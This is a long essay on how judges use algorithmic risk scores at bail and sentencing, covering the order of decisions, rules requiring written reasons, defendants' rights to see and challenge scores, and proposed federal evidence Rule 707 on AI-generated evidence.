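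In the experiments, people who combined their own view with a score generally did worse than the score alone. In the mid-Atlantic city, most judges' overrides also made their decisions less accurate. One judge was more optimistic, guessing that judges are right 50% of the time, the tool about 60%, and the two together about 80%.

The closest study with sitting judges changed when they saw an explanation, not when they saw the score. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) interviewed eight state judges who already used the PSA. The judges read about fictional defendants based on real Iowa cases and saw the PSA's recommendation from the start. After deciding, they saw how the recommendation would have changed if one fact about the defendant had been different, such as one fewer conviction, and could then revise their decision.

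The explanations changed none of the judges' decisions. At first the judges mistook the altered facts for real ones. Once they understood that the facts were hypothetical, they disregarded them, because they saw their job as deciding about the actual defendant. Even after coaching, they did not use the explanations to gauge how easily the model's answer could change. They may also have ignored the explanations because they had already committed to a decision. The study can't rule this out, because every judge decided before seeing an explanation.

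These results suggest that some otherwise sensible ways to present a score may not work. A judge who reads that a young defendant's score would be lower if he were 40 may dismiss the comparison because he isn't 40. The note about Reed has a better chance because it begins with a real event, his hospital stay. The judge could then treat the lower scores as a correction to the record rather than as facts about an imaginary person. Yacoby and colleagues did not test a note of this kind.

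### Detention first, treatment second

Garrett and Monahan propose another change to the order of decisions, in which courts would separate two questions that judges often answer together: whether to lock someone up, and what treatment or other services to arrange. Courts often receive an assessment of a person's needs, such as drug treatment or schooling, along with the risk score. Without guidance on how to combine them, a judge may take a need as a sign that the person is dangerous.

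Suppose Reed admits that he is addicted to painkillers and asks for help. A judge deciding everything at once might conclude that he is unstable and hold him in jail. Under the separate procedure, she would first ask whether he is likely to return to court and whether releasing him would be safe. If she released him, she would then choose a treatment program. His request for help would inform her choice of program but would not in itself be a reason to jail him.

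The two questions can conflict, as they did in Virginia. According to an evaluation by the National Center for State Courts, an unemployed, unmarried man under 20 started with nine points on the NVRA and lost the recommendation for an alternative sentence if he scored any more. Judges and probation officers knew that such men often reoffended, but they also considered them the group most in need of services. A single recommendation can't reflect both risk and need. A judge interviewed by DeMichele and colleagues described a similar problem with people who repeatedly return to court on public nuisance charges. The PSA rated them very high risk and the framework did not recommend release, which she thought counterproductive.

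However, the two questions aren't fully independent. Addiction can cause reoffending as well as being a need, and treatment can reduce that risk. At a bail hearing, the judge often has to decide whether anything short of custody would be enough, and she can't do that without knowing which programs have openings. If she decided whether to detain someone before considering treatment, she might jail a person whom a program would have made safe to release.

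In a workable version, the judge would learn at the first stage which services are available and could count them in favor of release. She could not detain a defendant merely because he needs a service or because the county doesn't offer it. She could still consider evidence that a defendant's addiction makes a particular crime or a missed hearing more likely.

Garrett and Monahan recommend the separation but did not test it. Some judges may already practice it to some degree. In Jonnson and Viljoen's small experiment, the risk rating led judges to choose a more intensive program for the high-risk adolescent but not a different placement.

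### The cost in a short hearing

Judges can make dozens of release decisions in one session, according to DeMichele and colleagues. In the mid-Atlantic city, hearings usually lasted less than five minutes. If each provisional entry took one minute, a session of 40 hearings would run 40 minutes longer.

One minute may be too little for careful thought. The participants in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' first experiment spent about half a minute on each of 50 cases, but they were reading a few lines about strangers. The judges in Yacoby and colleagues' study, who had to explain their thinking aloud, took an average of nearly 14 minutes per case. Thinking aloud is slow, and no court would require it. But a judge who has under five minutes for a case can't examine it in nearly as much depth, whatever order she follows.

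A court could save time by requiring the provisional entry only in cases where detention is a real possibility. It could pick those cases by the charge, or by whether the prosecutor has asked for detention. It should not pick them by their scores, because a judge who was asked for a provisional entry would then know that the score was high.

Another option is to require the entry in every case but a second look only when the judge's view differs from the recommendation. In Dane County, 30.1% of decisions made without the PSA went against its recommendation, so about three cases in ten would get a second look. This would miss cases in which the judge and the instrument make the same mistake, such as counting Reed's missed hearing against him regardless of why he missed it.

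Judges should make their provisional entry after the lawyers have spoken. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city generally decided from the report before the hearing began. If they made the entry at that point, the defense lawyer would have to argue against a decision already on record. The lawyers would also need another chance to speak once everyone had seen the score, which could easily take longer than the entry itself.

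### Drafts that reach the judge first

Some California judges now receive fuller advice than a score. *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (CalMatters, 2026) reported that courts in Los Angeles and Riverside counties were testing a tool from the company Learned Hand that drafts orders and writes research memos. Judges had used it mainly in civil cases, but documents that CalMatters obtained pointed to possible use in criminal cases.

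Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles County district attorney, worries that an AI-drafted ruling could subtly sway a judge who has not yet analyzed the case, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026). He sees the same danger in a tentative ruling written by a human clerk. Klapper, the chief executive of Learned Hand, replied that the tool only supports the judge, who can check where each point comes from.

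Checking the sources doesn't fully answer Hochman, because a judge can confirm that every case in a draft exists and supports the point without ever considering how the opposite ruling would read. A draft may be harder to resist than a risk score because it comes with an outcome and the arguments for it, leaving her less to work out herself. She could note her likely ruling and main reason before opening the draft, but she would have to read the case first, which is part of the work the tool is meant to save.

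## Written reasons for following or rejecting the score

Some courts require judges to explain how they used a risk score. Depending on the court, judges give the explanation on a form, in an order or on the hearing record, and must do so for every decision or only for those that go against the recommendation.

Requiring judges to write down their reasons for following or rejecting a score takes time, so it should slow down a judge who would otherwise approve whatever the matrix recommends. It should also expose weak grounds, since a judge who can't explain why she is detaining a defendant may notice that she has no good reason. And it leaves a record that a defense lawyer can challenge and a higher court can review.

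A stated reason doesn't help a defendant unless somebody acts on it. The Marshall Project's *Kentucky's Protracted Struggle to Get Rid of Bail* (2015) describes David Jones, a truck driver arrested in October 2013 on charges of distributing child pornography. Jones could not afford his bail. His public defender asked for a lower amount, pointing out that his risk score showed he was unlikely to miss court or be arrested again. Judges refused four times, citing the seriousness of the charge. That was a weak reason, because a serious charge does not show that a particular man will flee or commit another crime. Jones still spent 14 months in jail before a judge set bail that a relative could pay, and the charges were later dropped.

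### Paying to disagree

Because writing takes effort, a rule that requires it only for departures makes disagreeing with the recommendation more expensive than agreeing. Let *B* be the benefit a judge expects from departing instead of following, *d* the cost of writing reasons for a departure, and *f* the cost of writing reasons for following. She departs when

*B* > *d* − *f*

If no rule requires written reasons, *f* and *d* are both zero, and the judge departs from the score whenever she sees any benefit in doing so. If only departures need reasons, *f* is zero and she departs only when *B* is greater than *d*. If she must write reasons either way and both take equally long, *f* and *d* cancel out. She then departs whenever *B* is above zero, as she would without a rule, but she spends time writing in every case.

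Suppose a judge has 400 cases and, without a rule on written reasons, would follow the recommendation in 300 of them. A new rule requires her to write reasons only when she departs from the recommendation, which takes five minutes. In 30 of the 100 cases where she would like to depart, she doesn't care enough to spend the five minutes, so she follows the recommendation. Her agreement rate rises from 75% to 82.5%, although she hasn't changed her mind about any defendant.

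Losing those 30 departures might not do much harm in a court like the mid-Atlantic city's, where most judges' overrides made their decisions less accurate. But the effort of writing reasons removes the departures that a judge feels least strongly about or has least time for, which aren't necessarily the worst ones. A judge who wrongly believes that an out-of-state address matters a great deal will still write it down.

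A departures-only rule also burdens departures toward release more than departures toward detention. If Albright is right about blame, releasing someone whom the matrix would detain is already risky for a judge's career, and the rule adds paperwork to that decision.

In the inequality, *B* is fixed, but a reasons rule is supposed to change it. For example, a judge writing down her reason for departing from the score might realize that it is a prior conviction the score has already counted. If the rule requires reasons only for departures, a judge about to follow a bad recommendation doesn't have to write any, so she can't discover her mistake this way.

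### Reed's case on three forms

Suppose Reed appears in New Orleans, where his scores place him at Level 4, with two meetings and two phone calls a month. His lawyer explains that he missed his hearing because he was in the hospital, and the judge thinks Level 2 would be enough. The court might give her any of these invented forms:

| Form | To order Level 4 | To order Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No reasons | Tick a box | Tick a box |
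| Reasons for departures | Tick a box | Tick a box and write: "He missed court because he was in the hospital. Without that, his scores put him at Level 2." |
| Reasons either way | Tick a box and write: "New arrest eight months after release on a drug charge. The hospital stay explains the missed hearing but not the arrest." | Tick a box and write the same reason as on the second form |

With the first form, nobody can tell afterwards whether the judge took the hospital stay into account. With the second, she can save a minute or two by ordering Level 4. If she has a dozen cases left before lunch, she may do so, and Reed will have to report to an officer twice a month because she was busy. Nobody will be able to tell from the form whether she listened to his lawyer.

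The third form removes that temptation only if following the recommendation takes as much work as rejecting it. If a judge can just write "I agree with the assessment", following it takes almost no work, and the third form has the same effect as the second. To prevent this, the form could require the judge to state the strongest fact against her order. A judge ordering Level 4 would then have to mention the hospital and explain why it did not change her mind.

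The form should also let judges cite a fact that the score already counts, such as Reed's pending drug charge, only as a reason to follow the score, not to go above Level 4.

### "Flight risk" in Kentucky

In 2013, when Kentucky adopted the PSA, its Supreme Court ordered judges to speed up the release of low- and moderate-risk defendants and to give written reasons if they required cash instead. The Marshall Project says the duty to explain dates from the state's 2011 bail law. It found that some judges simply wrote or said "flight risk" or "danger", but did not report how many.

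The 2011 statute may have encouraged such answers. Under Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), a court "shall" release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, but the clauses on their release do not mention written reasons. That requirement comes later and applies to a different benefit, a credit of $100 toward bail for each day in jail. A judge may deny the credit to a defendant she finds "to present a flight risk or to be a danger to others", but must then document her reasons in a written order.

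The judges' short answers therefore closely match the wording of the legal exception. "Flight risk" is the conclusion a judge has to reach, and her reasons should be the facts that led her to it, such as a plane ticket or a string of missed hearings. One section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes (2011) provides for release without money bail for people whose drug charges are likely to lead to probation, and another section limits bail for some misdemeanors. Both also make an exception for flight risk or danger and require reasons in a written order. A later presentation by the Kentucky Court of Justice reproduces the bail-credit clause with the same two grounds.

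In the inequality, the effort of departing from the score is close to zero for a judge who can give her reason in two words. The rule therefore gives her little incentive to follow the score and little reason to think about it. Kentucky's results fit this. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (2021) reported that judges there were still requiring money bail from low- and moderate-risk people, and that release conditions varied significantly for similar defendants across the state. The reasons rule may still have had some effect, but Kentucky introduced it alongside other changes, and no study has isolated its effect.

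Some Kentucky judges had better reasons than the ones they gave on the forms. Julie Goodman and other judges in Fayette County lost confidence in the PSA when it rated several people charged with escaping from custody as low or moderate risk. One judge called this "a running joke". In a few more seconds, a judge could have written "charged with escape, which the score does not count" instead of "flight risk". The defense would then have had something specific to answer, and the state would have learned of a possible gap in the instrument.

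A judge may also have a reason that he can't put on a form, such as fear of the newspapers. In 2014 Judge Sean Delahanty set bail of $10,000 in cash for Donald Hayes, a 67-year-old with no criminal record who had shot a man and claimed self-defense. The PSA had rated Hayes a low risk. Delahanty later called the decision "cowardly" and thought he should have paid attention to the PSA instead of "possible political fallout" and released Hayes without money bail. A judge with that fear could write "danger" on the form instead, and on a murder charge few people would question it.

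The judges Esthappan interviewed already used scores to defend decisions they had reached on other grounds, and a rule requiring written reasons would give them another place to do so. A reviewer couldn't detect this from a single form and would have to compare many forms from the same judge.

### New Jersey's mixed rule

Under New Jersey's bail reform statute, a judge whose release order goes against the recommendation must explain why in the document that authorizes the release. If she instead detains the defendant, she must give written findings and reasons whatever the recommendation was.

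This combination is more sensible than a departures-only rule. If the recommended monitoring level for Reed is 2, a New Jersey judge must explain her choice only if she picks level 1 or level 3. That tilts her toward level 2, but a mistake would affect only a few meetings between Reed and his supervising officer. For detention, where a mistake does far more harm, she must give written reasons even if she agrees with the recommendation.

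When the recommendation is against release, judges still have an incentive to follow it. They must give written reasons whether they detain or release the defendant, so the paperwork is roughly equal, but only releasing him exposes them to blame if the defendant commits another crime.

The statute does not specify how detailed an explanation for a departure must be, so a judge could presumably write one as brief as the Kentucky answers. No published study appears to examine what New Jersey's judges write.

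### What Virginia's judges expected

Virginia's judges must give reasons when they depart from the sentencing guidelines. But refusing an alternative sentence to a low-risk offender does not count as a departure, so judges can reject the NVRA's recommendation without giving a reason.

The 2017–18 survey of Virginia judges, which went to all 161 on the state's circuit courts, also asked about introducing a rule that judges give written reasons for refusing an alternative sentence. Of the 85 who replied, about six in ten thought the rule would make judges use alternative sentences more often, but two-thirds opposed it. At least a quarter must therefore have opposed the rule even though they thought it would increase the use of alternative sentences.

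The judges' forecast does not show that requiring written reasons makes judges think harder, because a judge would answer yes whether they expected colleagues to reconsider their refusals or to give in to avoid the paperwork. The judges who replied may also have had stronger views than the 76 who did not.

The written comments were mostly about time. One judge complained that more paperwork would take judges away from hearing and deciding cases. Another estimated that explaining would take 3 to 10 minutes per sentencing and called this "an unnecessary drag on our criminal dockets".

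Writing reasons would take each judge little time, given that each decision may send someone to prison. In fiscal year 2016, Virginia's judges refused alternative sentences to 1,963 low-risk offenders, or about 12 per judge. At 3 to 10 minutes each, a judge would spend between 37 minutes and two hours a year explaining these refusals. If judges had to give reasons whether they granted or refused an alternative sentence, covering all 3,396 low-risk offenders would take each judge between one and three and a half hours a year.

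The objection is much stronger at bail hearings. In a session of 40 hearings, three minutes of writing per case would add two hours. If judges had to explain only departures, and departed as often as those in the mid-Atlantic city, the extra time would be about 20 minutes. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to require written opinions in a Texas county's bail cases partly because the requirement would mean 50,000 opinions a year. A busy bail court could follow New Jersey and require reasons only when a judge detains a defendant, including by setting money bail the defendant cannot pay, whether or not the decision follows the score.

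Requiring written reasons also can't create sentencing alternatives where they are lacking. Seven in ten of the Virginia judges rated the alternatives in their area, such as outpatient drug treatment, as less than adequate. A judge with nowhere to send an offender could honestly give that as the reason for refusing an alternative sentence, and would have to refuse again in the next case.

### Drop-down menus

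Virginia has tested a web-based system for its sentencing worksheets across the state. A system like this could let the judge pick from a list of common reasons for refusing an alternative sentence, which would take a few seconds. The reasons could include that no suitable program exists locally, that the offender is unlikely to respond to treatment, or that his risk is higher than the NVRA indicates.

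Reasons chosen from a menu are easy to count, whereas somebody would have to read and classify every handwritten note. If judges in one county chose "no suitable program" for half their refusals, officials would know that the county needed treatment places more than training for judges.

A menu also makes it easy to give a reason without having one. A judge in a hurry may click whatever is at the top, and a judge with no reason in mind may find a respectable one on the list. The option "Risk higher than indicated" is no more informative than "flight risk", and unusual facts, like Reed's hospital stay, are unlikely to be listed.

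Administrators could check for routine clicking by listing the reasons in a random order each time. With five reasons, each position on the list should get about 20% of the clicks if judges choose by the reason itself. Suppose the top position gets 45%. If a share *r* of clicks go to the top whichever reason is there, and the rest depend on the reason, then *r* + (1 − *r*)/5 = 0.45, so about 31% of the recorded reasons would be meaningless. The check would not detect a judge who always looks for the same convenient reason.

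If judges must give reasons only when they depart from the score, letting them choose a reason from a menu removes most of the extra work of disagreeing, but also most of the need to stop and think. A better form would add a line for the fact behind the reason. A judge who chose "risk higher than indicated" would have to add something like "threatened the store clerk on Tuesday". This would take perhaps 20 seconds and give the other side something specific to dispute.

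### Does having to justify a decision improve it?

Psychologists have studied this question mostly outside courts. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments and concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think more carefully. Accountability works best when people know before they form an opinion that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience cares about accuracy and how the decision was reached, rather than about a particular result. People tend to move toward what the audience wants if they know it, and to defend a position they have already committed to.

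A rule that requires judges to give reasons only when they depart from the recommendation does badly by these standards. The printed recommendation shows judges which answer the court's administrators favor, and having to explain any other answer confirms it. A judge who starts writing after she has announced her order is likely to defend it. Kentucky judges may also have had few readers for their reasons, since defendants rarely succeed in appealing bail decisions.

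In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people use an automated aid in a flight simulation. Participants whom the researchers held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors from trusting the aid too much. This is encouraging, but the participants could find the right answers by checking other instruments, and a judge has no similar way to check whether Reed will come to court.

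Giving reasons can also make judgments worse. In *Thinking Too Much*, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991) asked some students to analyze why they liked or disliked several jams before rating them. These students' ratings agreed less with experts' ratings than did those of students who had simply tasted the jams. One explanation is that people who must give reasons favor whatever is easy to put into words. A judge may likewise cite the fact that a defendant "lives out of state" because it is easy to write on a form, even if it predicts little. However, sentencing is not a matter of taste, and defendants have a claim to reasons.

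No court appears to have run a randomized trial of a rule requiring judges to give reasons for following or rejecting risk scores. A court could run one similar to Dane County's test of the PSA. In even-numbered cases, the form would require reasons whether the judge followed or rejected the recommendation, while in odd-numbered cases it would require them only for rejecting it. If judges agreed with the recommendation more often in the odd-numbered cases, that would suggest they were following it to avoid writing. To find out whether the fuller form led to better decisions, researchers would also have to compare missed hearings, new arrests and needless detention.

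## Challenging the score at the hearing

A judge who has to write down her reasons must find a score's weak points by herself. At a contested hearing, a defense lawyer looks for them on behalf of a client who may go to jail, and the judge has to respond to what the lawyer finds. This could get even a judge who usually approves whatever the matrix recommends to stop and think, provided the lawyer has seen how staff calculated the score.

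### What a lawyer can dispute

An input to the score may be wrong. For example, staff may have recorded a dismissed charge as a conviction or confused two people with the same name. Challenges to inputs are usually the easiest to win, because a single document can settle them in minutes.

A lawyer can also accept the score and dispute the category, for example by reminding the judge that most people with a PSA violence flag in New Mexico had no new violent offense on record. The lawyer can also argue that nobody has tested the instrument on the local population, or that a score means something different there than elsewhere, as with the PSA in Calaveras County and New Mexico. Making this argument well usually requires an expert, or at least a published validation study.

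The instrument may also predict a different event from the one the legal standard concerns. If a prosecutor wants to detain Reed on the ground that he is likely to commit serious violence, his lawyer can point out that the PSA's new-arrest score counts even a misdemeanor citation. She needs only the scoring manual and the statute to show this.

None of these arguments applies to Reed's hospital stay. The officer followed the manual when counting the missed hearing, so the lawyer can't have it removed and must persuade the judge to give it less weight.

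### Another man's conviction

Suppose the officer searching for Reed's record also picks up a felony assault conviction that belongs to another man with the same name, who served six months in jail. The PSA's new-arrest score would change like this:

| Recorded fact | Reed's own record | With the other man's conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Charge pending at time of arrest | 3 | 3 |
| Missed hearing in past two years | 1 | 1 |
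| Misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 |
| Felony conviction | 0 | 1 |
| Violent conviction | 0 | 1 |
| Past sentence of 14 days or more | 0 | 2 |
| **Total points** | **5** | **9** |
| **Score on a scale of 1 to 6** | **4** | **6** |

The mistake adds four points because the PSA counts the same conviction as a felony, as a violent offense and as a jail sentence. In a court that labels scores of 3 and 4 moderate and scores of 5 and 6 high, the four extra points would move Reed from moderate to high risk. He would also fail the early steps of New Jersey's framework, which he otherwise passes partly because he has no score of 6.

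The PSA report lists the events behind each input, so Reed's lawyer could ask him about the assault and then compare the birth dates or fingerprint records. Once she showed that the conviction belonged to someone else, the officer could remove it and recalculate the score. If she had received only the final scores, she could not have found out why Reed scored a 6, even though he insisted that his record was short.

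She should make the correction before the judge sees the report, if she can. In the anchoring experiment with COMPAS, participants' ratings followed scores that the researchers had deliberately changed. A judge who has read "6" may still think of Reed as dangerous after the officer corrects it to 4.

### False and undisclosed information

The right to correct a record at sentencing goes back to Justice Jackson's opinion in *Townsend v. Burke* (1948). Townsend had pleaded guilty without a lawyer to two robberies and two burglaries in Pennsylvania. The judge read out a list of earlier charges and sentenced him to 10 to 20 years. But a magistrate had dismissed one of those charges, and courts had found Townsend not guilty of two others. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a sentence based on "materially untrue" assumptions about his record, which he had no lawyer to correct, violated due process.

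Jackson added that a mere mistake of fact would not always violate due process, and that even a wrong judgment might be constitutional if the judge had searched carefully for the truth. He didn't specify how serious an error must be, or decide how the case would have come out if Townsend had had a lawyer who missed the mistakes. In *United States v. Tucker* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court applied *Townsend* to a sentence based partly on "misinformation of constitutional magnitude" about earlier convictions.

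Attributing the other man's assault to Reed is the kind of error *Townsend* covers, since it is a false statement about Reed's record. It is harder to use *Townsend* against a score whose inputs are all correct. A 20% chance of a violent arrest is not "materially untrue" merely because the defendant would not have been arrested for violence. The lawyer would have to show that the estimate was wrong for people like the defendant, perhaps because the developer had never tested the instrument on them.

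A defendant can't correct information he never sees. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the trial judge rejected the jury's recommendation of life imprisonment and imposed a death sentence, relying partly on pages of a presentence report that the defense had not received. Florida's highest court upheld the sentence without reading those pages. The U.S. Supreme Court vacated the sentence. Justice Stevens wrote that the defendant had no chance to "deny or explain" some of the information that led to it.

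Only two other justices joined that opinion, and it concerned a death sentence. It did not settle whether someone facing probation or a year in prison has the same right to see everything the judge reads. Because *Townsend* and *Gardner* both concern sentencing, a defendant disputing a score at a bail hearing would probably have to rely on the general balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*.

### Access to the whole assessment

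State courts have since had to decide what a defendant may see when the information is a risk score. Anthony Malenchik pleaded guilty in Indiana to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. His presentence report scored him 41, or "High Risk/Needs", on the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), a questionnaire that covers criminal history, work, family, friends and attitudes. The judge mentioned the score when sentencing him to six years, with two suspended.

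In *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court upheld the sentence. Justice Dickson wrote that a score is neither an aggravating nor a mitigating circumstance and may not determine the length of a sentence. A judge may use it to decide how the offender serves the sentence, including whether to suspend all or part of it. As in *State v. Loomis*, the distinction is slight, because a judge who refuses to suspend a sentence because of a high score sends the offender to prison for longer.

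The rule limits the defense too. On the same day, the court decided *J.S. v. State* (2010), in which a defendant complained that the trial judge had not treated his fairly low LSI-R score as mitigating. Under *Malenchik*, the score could not be a mitigating circumstance in itself, but a defendant may still cite a low score when asking for a suspended sentence.

Malenchik also objected that defense lawyers did not receive the scoring sheets before sentencing. Dickson replied that the defendant sees the results in the presentence report, and can offer contrary evidence or challenge how the officer gave the test or how useful it is in his case. But such a challenge is difficult to make from the results alone, because many LSI-R questions require the officer to make a judgment, such as whether someone has "some room for improvement" in an area of life. A lawyer who knows only that the total is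 41 can't tell which of these judgments to dispute, and the court did not explain how she could.

Seven years later, a Kansas appeals court required much fuller disclosure. John Walls had pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat, and state guidelines called for probation. The LSI-R rated him high risk, which allowed the judge to place him under the stricter supervision of community corrections. Walls thought the rating was wrong because he had no violent record and no drug or alcohol problem. His lawyer asked for the whole assessment and received only the cover page, which listed totals for general topics. The trial judge refused to order more. State law required courts to share "diagnostic reports", but he thought only a medical provider could write one.

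In *State of Kansas v. John Keith Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals overturned Walls's sentence. The court held that the LSI-R was part of the presentence report, so state law entitled the defense to every question, answer and item score. It also held that withholding them violated procedural due process, because Walls had no chance to check the accuracy of information the trial judge had to rely on.

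*Walls* gives defense lawyers most of what they need to find a wrong input, but it is a narrow precedent. The Kansas Court of Appeals did not designate the opinion for publication, which limits its authority in later cases. Kansas law also made the rating a legal condition for community corrections, while most courts treat a score as advice. A prosecutor elsewhere could argue that a defendant has less need to inspect a score the judge was free to ignore, though that argument is weak if the judge used the score. Walls also had not asked for proprietary material, and the court excluded it from the order, so the case did not settle whether a defendant may see how the developer weighs the answers.

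### Objecting in time

A lawyer who does not object to a risk score at sentencing may lose the right to challenge it on appeal. Montez Guise pleaded guilty in Iowa to burglary after breaking into his former girlfriend's apartment. Prosecutors recommended a suspended sentence, but the judge sent him to prison for up to ten years. The defense had not objected to the one sentence in his presentence report about the Iowa Risk Revised, a risk assessment instrument, which stated that he "should be supervised at an intensive level".

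An appeals court threw out Guise's sentence because it found that the legislature had not authorized using the instrument at sentencing. In *State of Iowa vs. Montez Javon Lamont Guise*, the Iowa Supreme Court reversed that decision because Guise had never made the argument. Justice Wiggins (2018) wrote that Guise also could not raise due process for the first time on appeal. The record contained too little to decide whether his lawyer had been incompetent, though Guise could pursue that claim in a separate case. The court therefore did not decide whether Iowa judges had authority to use the instrument or whether using it was fair.

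Justice Brent Appel agreed with the result but wrote separately about what a fair challenge would require. He wrote that under Iowa law, courts need the statistics behind a conclusion, and that a conclusion without them should not be "paraded around our courtrooms". He compared risk scores to the FBI's bullet-matching analysis, which expert witnesses had presented for years without explaining how little a match meant. Nobody in Guise's case knew whether researchers had tested the instrument on Iowans or what data it was based on.

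Appel also asked whether the instrument counted arrests that did not lead to a conviction. Iowa judges may not consider these arrests at sentencing, and he saw no reason why they should come in "the back door" as part of a score. This is a strong objection. If a judge may not add a year to a sentence because of a dismissed charge, it is hard to justify relying on a score that the same charge raised.

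The defense usually receives the presentence report only a few days before the hearing. Appel thought this was enough time to ask the judge to recognize an instrument's limits, but not to challenge its reliability. For that, the defense would need an expert, an indigent defendant would need the court's approval to hire one, and the state would want its own. The challenge might delay the hearing for weeks, which the defendant could spend in jail. A defendant who expects probation may reasonably decide not to challenge the score. Appel concluded that a court should not use a score if it can't give the defendant an adequate opportunity to challenge it.

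A later Iowa case involved an input that was accurate but out of date. Ryan Allen objected to a risk assessment that counted his unemployment before prison, although he now had a prison job. The Iowa Court of Appeals (2025) upheld his sentence, finding that the trial judge had properly exercised discretion in considering the assessment. Allen had not preserved his three other arguments for appeal.

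### Secret formulas

Even a lawyer who has every answer on an assessment may not know how much each one affects the score. In *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail*, the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler (2017) described the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation who was denied parole after receiving a high COMPAS score. He found a mistake in one of the answers on his assessment. But Northpointe kept the weights secret, so he couldn't show how much the mistake had raised his score.

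Brandon Garrett and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argue in *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024) that defendants should have a right to tools people can understand. They call a tool a "black box" if it is too complicated to follow or its owner keeps it secret, and a "glass box" if anyone can see how it reaches each result. They argue that simple models can do as well as black boxes or better, especially in criminal justice, where records contain many errors and lawyers need to be able to find them. Judges often assume instead that black boxes are more accurate and that this accuracy requires secrecy.

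In earlier work on Florida data, Rudin and other researchers built a model that was about as accurate as COMPAS. It predicted a new arrest within two years for three groups:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses
- anyone with more than three prior offenses

Reed is 27 and has one conviction, so the model would predict no arrest. His lawyer could check in seconds both that prediction and that mistakenly adding one conviction to his record would not change it. She could also see that the model predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with no record. A court might well refuse to use such a rule, but it could at least debate it openly. A similar effect of age inside COMPAS would be much harder to notice.

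This result comes from one county's records, so a simple model may not match every commercial tool. But the PSA, whose weights are public, is about as accurate as other pretrial instruments. Courts that choose a secret tool should therefore have to show that it predicts better than a public one.

Vendors reply that secrecy protects their investment. A Northpointe executive said in 2016 that the algorithms were a core piece of the company's business. The company, now called equivant, also denies that COMPAS is as mysterious as its critics say. After researchers wrote that COMPAS used 137 inputs, equivant answered that most of these concerned a person's needs and that its risk assessment used only six.

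This answers the complaint about complexity but not the one about secrecy, because Rodríguez needed to know how much his wrong answer changed his score. It may also weaken the commercial argument for secrecy, since a competitor could probably build a six-input model from its own data without seeing equivant's. In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), Wexler argues that courts can protect genuine secrets with an order that lets the defense examine them but not share them. Such an order would help a defendant who has an expert and several weeks to prepare, but a public defender with five minutes needs weights that are already public.

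### Lawyers at the first hearing

Roughly half of American counties provide no lawyer when a judge first considers bail, according to *The Impact of Defense Counsel at Bail Hearings* (Anwar, Bushway and Engberg, 2023). In the paper's field experiment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, having a public defender at the first hearing reduced both money bail and detention. Defendants were no more likely to miss their next hearing, but arrests for theft rose for a short time. The researchers calculated that a theft would have to be at least 8.5 times as costly as a day of detention for the costs of the change to outweigh its benefits.

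*Do Attorneys Really Matter?* (Colbert, Paternoster and Bushway, 2002), an older study in Baltimore, also found that lawyers had a large effect. More than two and a half times as many defendants with lawyers as without them were released on a promise to return.

These are good reasons to provide lawyers, but the results do not show that lawyers changed how judges used risk scores. A lawyer can win release by describing her client's job and family without mentioning the score. She may also quote a low score without examining it, as some judges do. Having a lawyer present also does not guarantee a challenge, as the perfunctory hearings in the mid-Atlantic city showed.

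A court could test whether seeing the scoring sheet early helps lawyers challenge the score. It could provide a lawyer in every case but send the lawyer the full sheet an hour before the hearing in only half of them, chosen at random. Researchers could then compare how many errors the lawyers corrected in each group, and how judges decided the cases where the score was misleading.

### Rules of evidence and proposed Rule 707

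At trial, a lawyer could try to keep out an unreliable score. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert testimony to be based on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. But Rule 1101 exempts sentencing and bail decisions from nearly all the federal evidence rules, and many states have similar exemptions. Dickson rejected Malenchik's objection under Indiana's version of Rule 702 because the state's evidence rules, apart from those on privilege, do not apply at sentencing.

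Evidence rules exist largely to keep jurors from hearing things that might mislead them, and no jury sits at a bail hearing or an ordinary sentencing. Courts also want sentencing judges to know as much as possible about the offender. In *Williams v. New York* (1949), the Supreme Court upheld a death sentence even though the judge had considered out-of-court information from people the defendant could not cross-examine. Bail hearings also have to move quickly, since the judge often has to decide within a day or two of the arrest. The exemption from the evidence rules does not remove the due process right to a sentence based on reliable information, but the defense has to argue reliability under a much vaguer standard.

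A proposed federal rule on computer-generated evidence, Rule 707, would not change this. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted it to stop lawyers from avoiding Rule 702 by presenting a program's output without an expert, and published it for comment in August 2025. Many commenters, including the American Civil Liberties Union, thought courts already faced this problem, especially in criminal cases. A few saw no need for a rule yet, and most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad.

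In May 2026, the committee decided not to advance the proposal and wrote a new draft. According to Judge Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), the new draft covers "artificial intelligence", requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system produced its result. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* notes that the judiciary's Standing Committee also declined to act in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that it would be more than three years before any version could take effect.

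The advisory committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether the rule was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The states have not agreed on a solution either, according to law professor Jeffrey Bellin's abstract in Solum (2026), *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*.

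The new draft defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for goals that people set. The PSA's software arguably fits this definition. But the draft's title limits it to evidence "Presented at Trial", and federal rules do not bind the state courts that make most bail and sentencing decisions.

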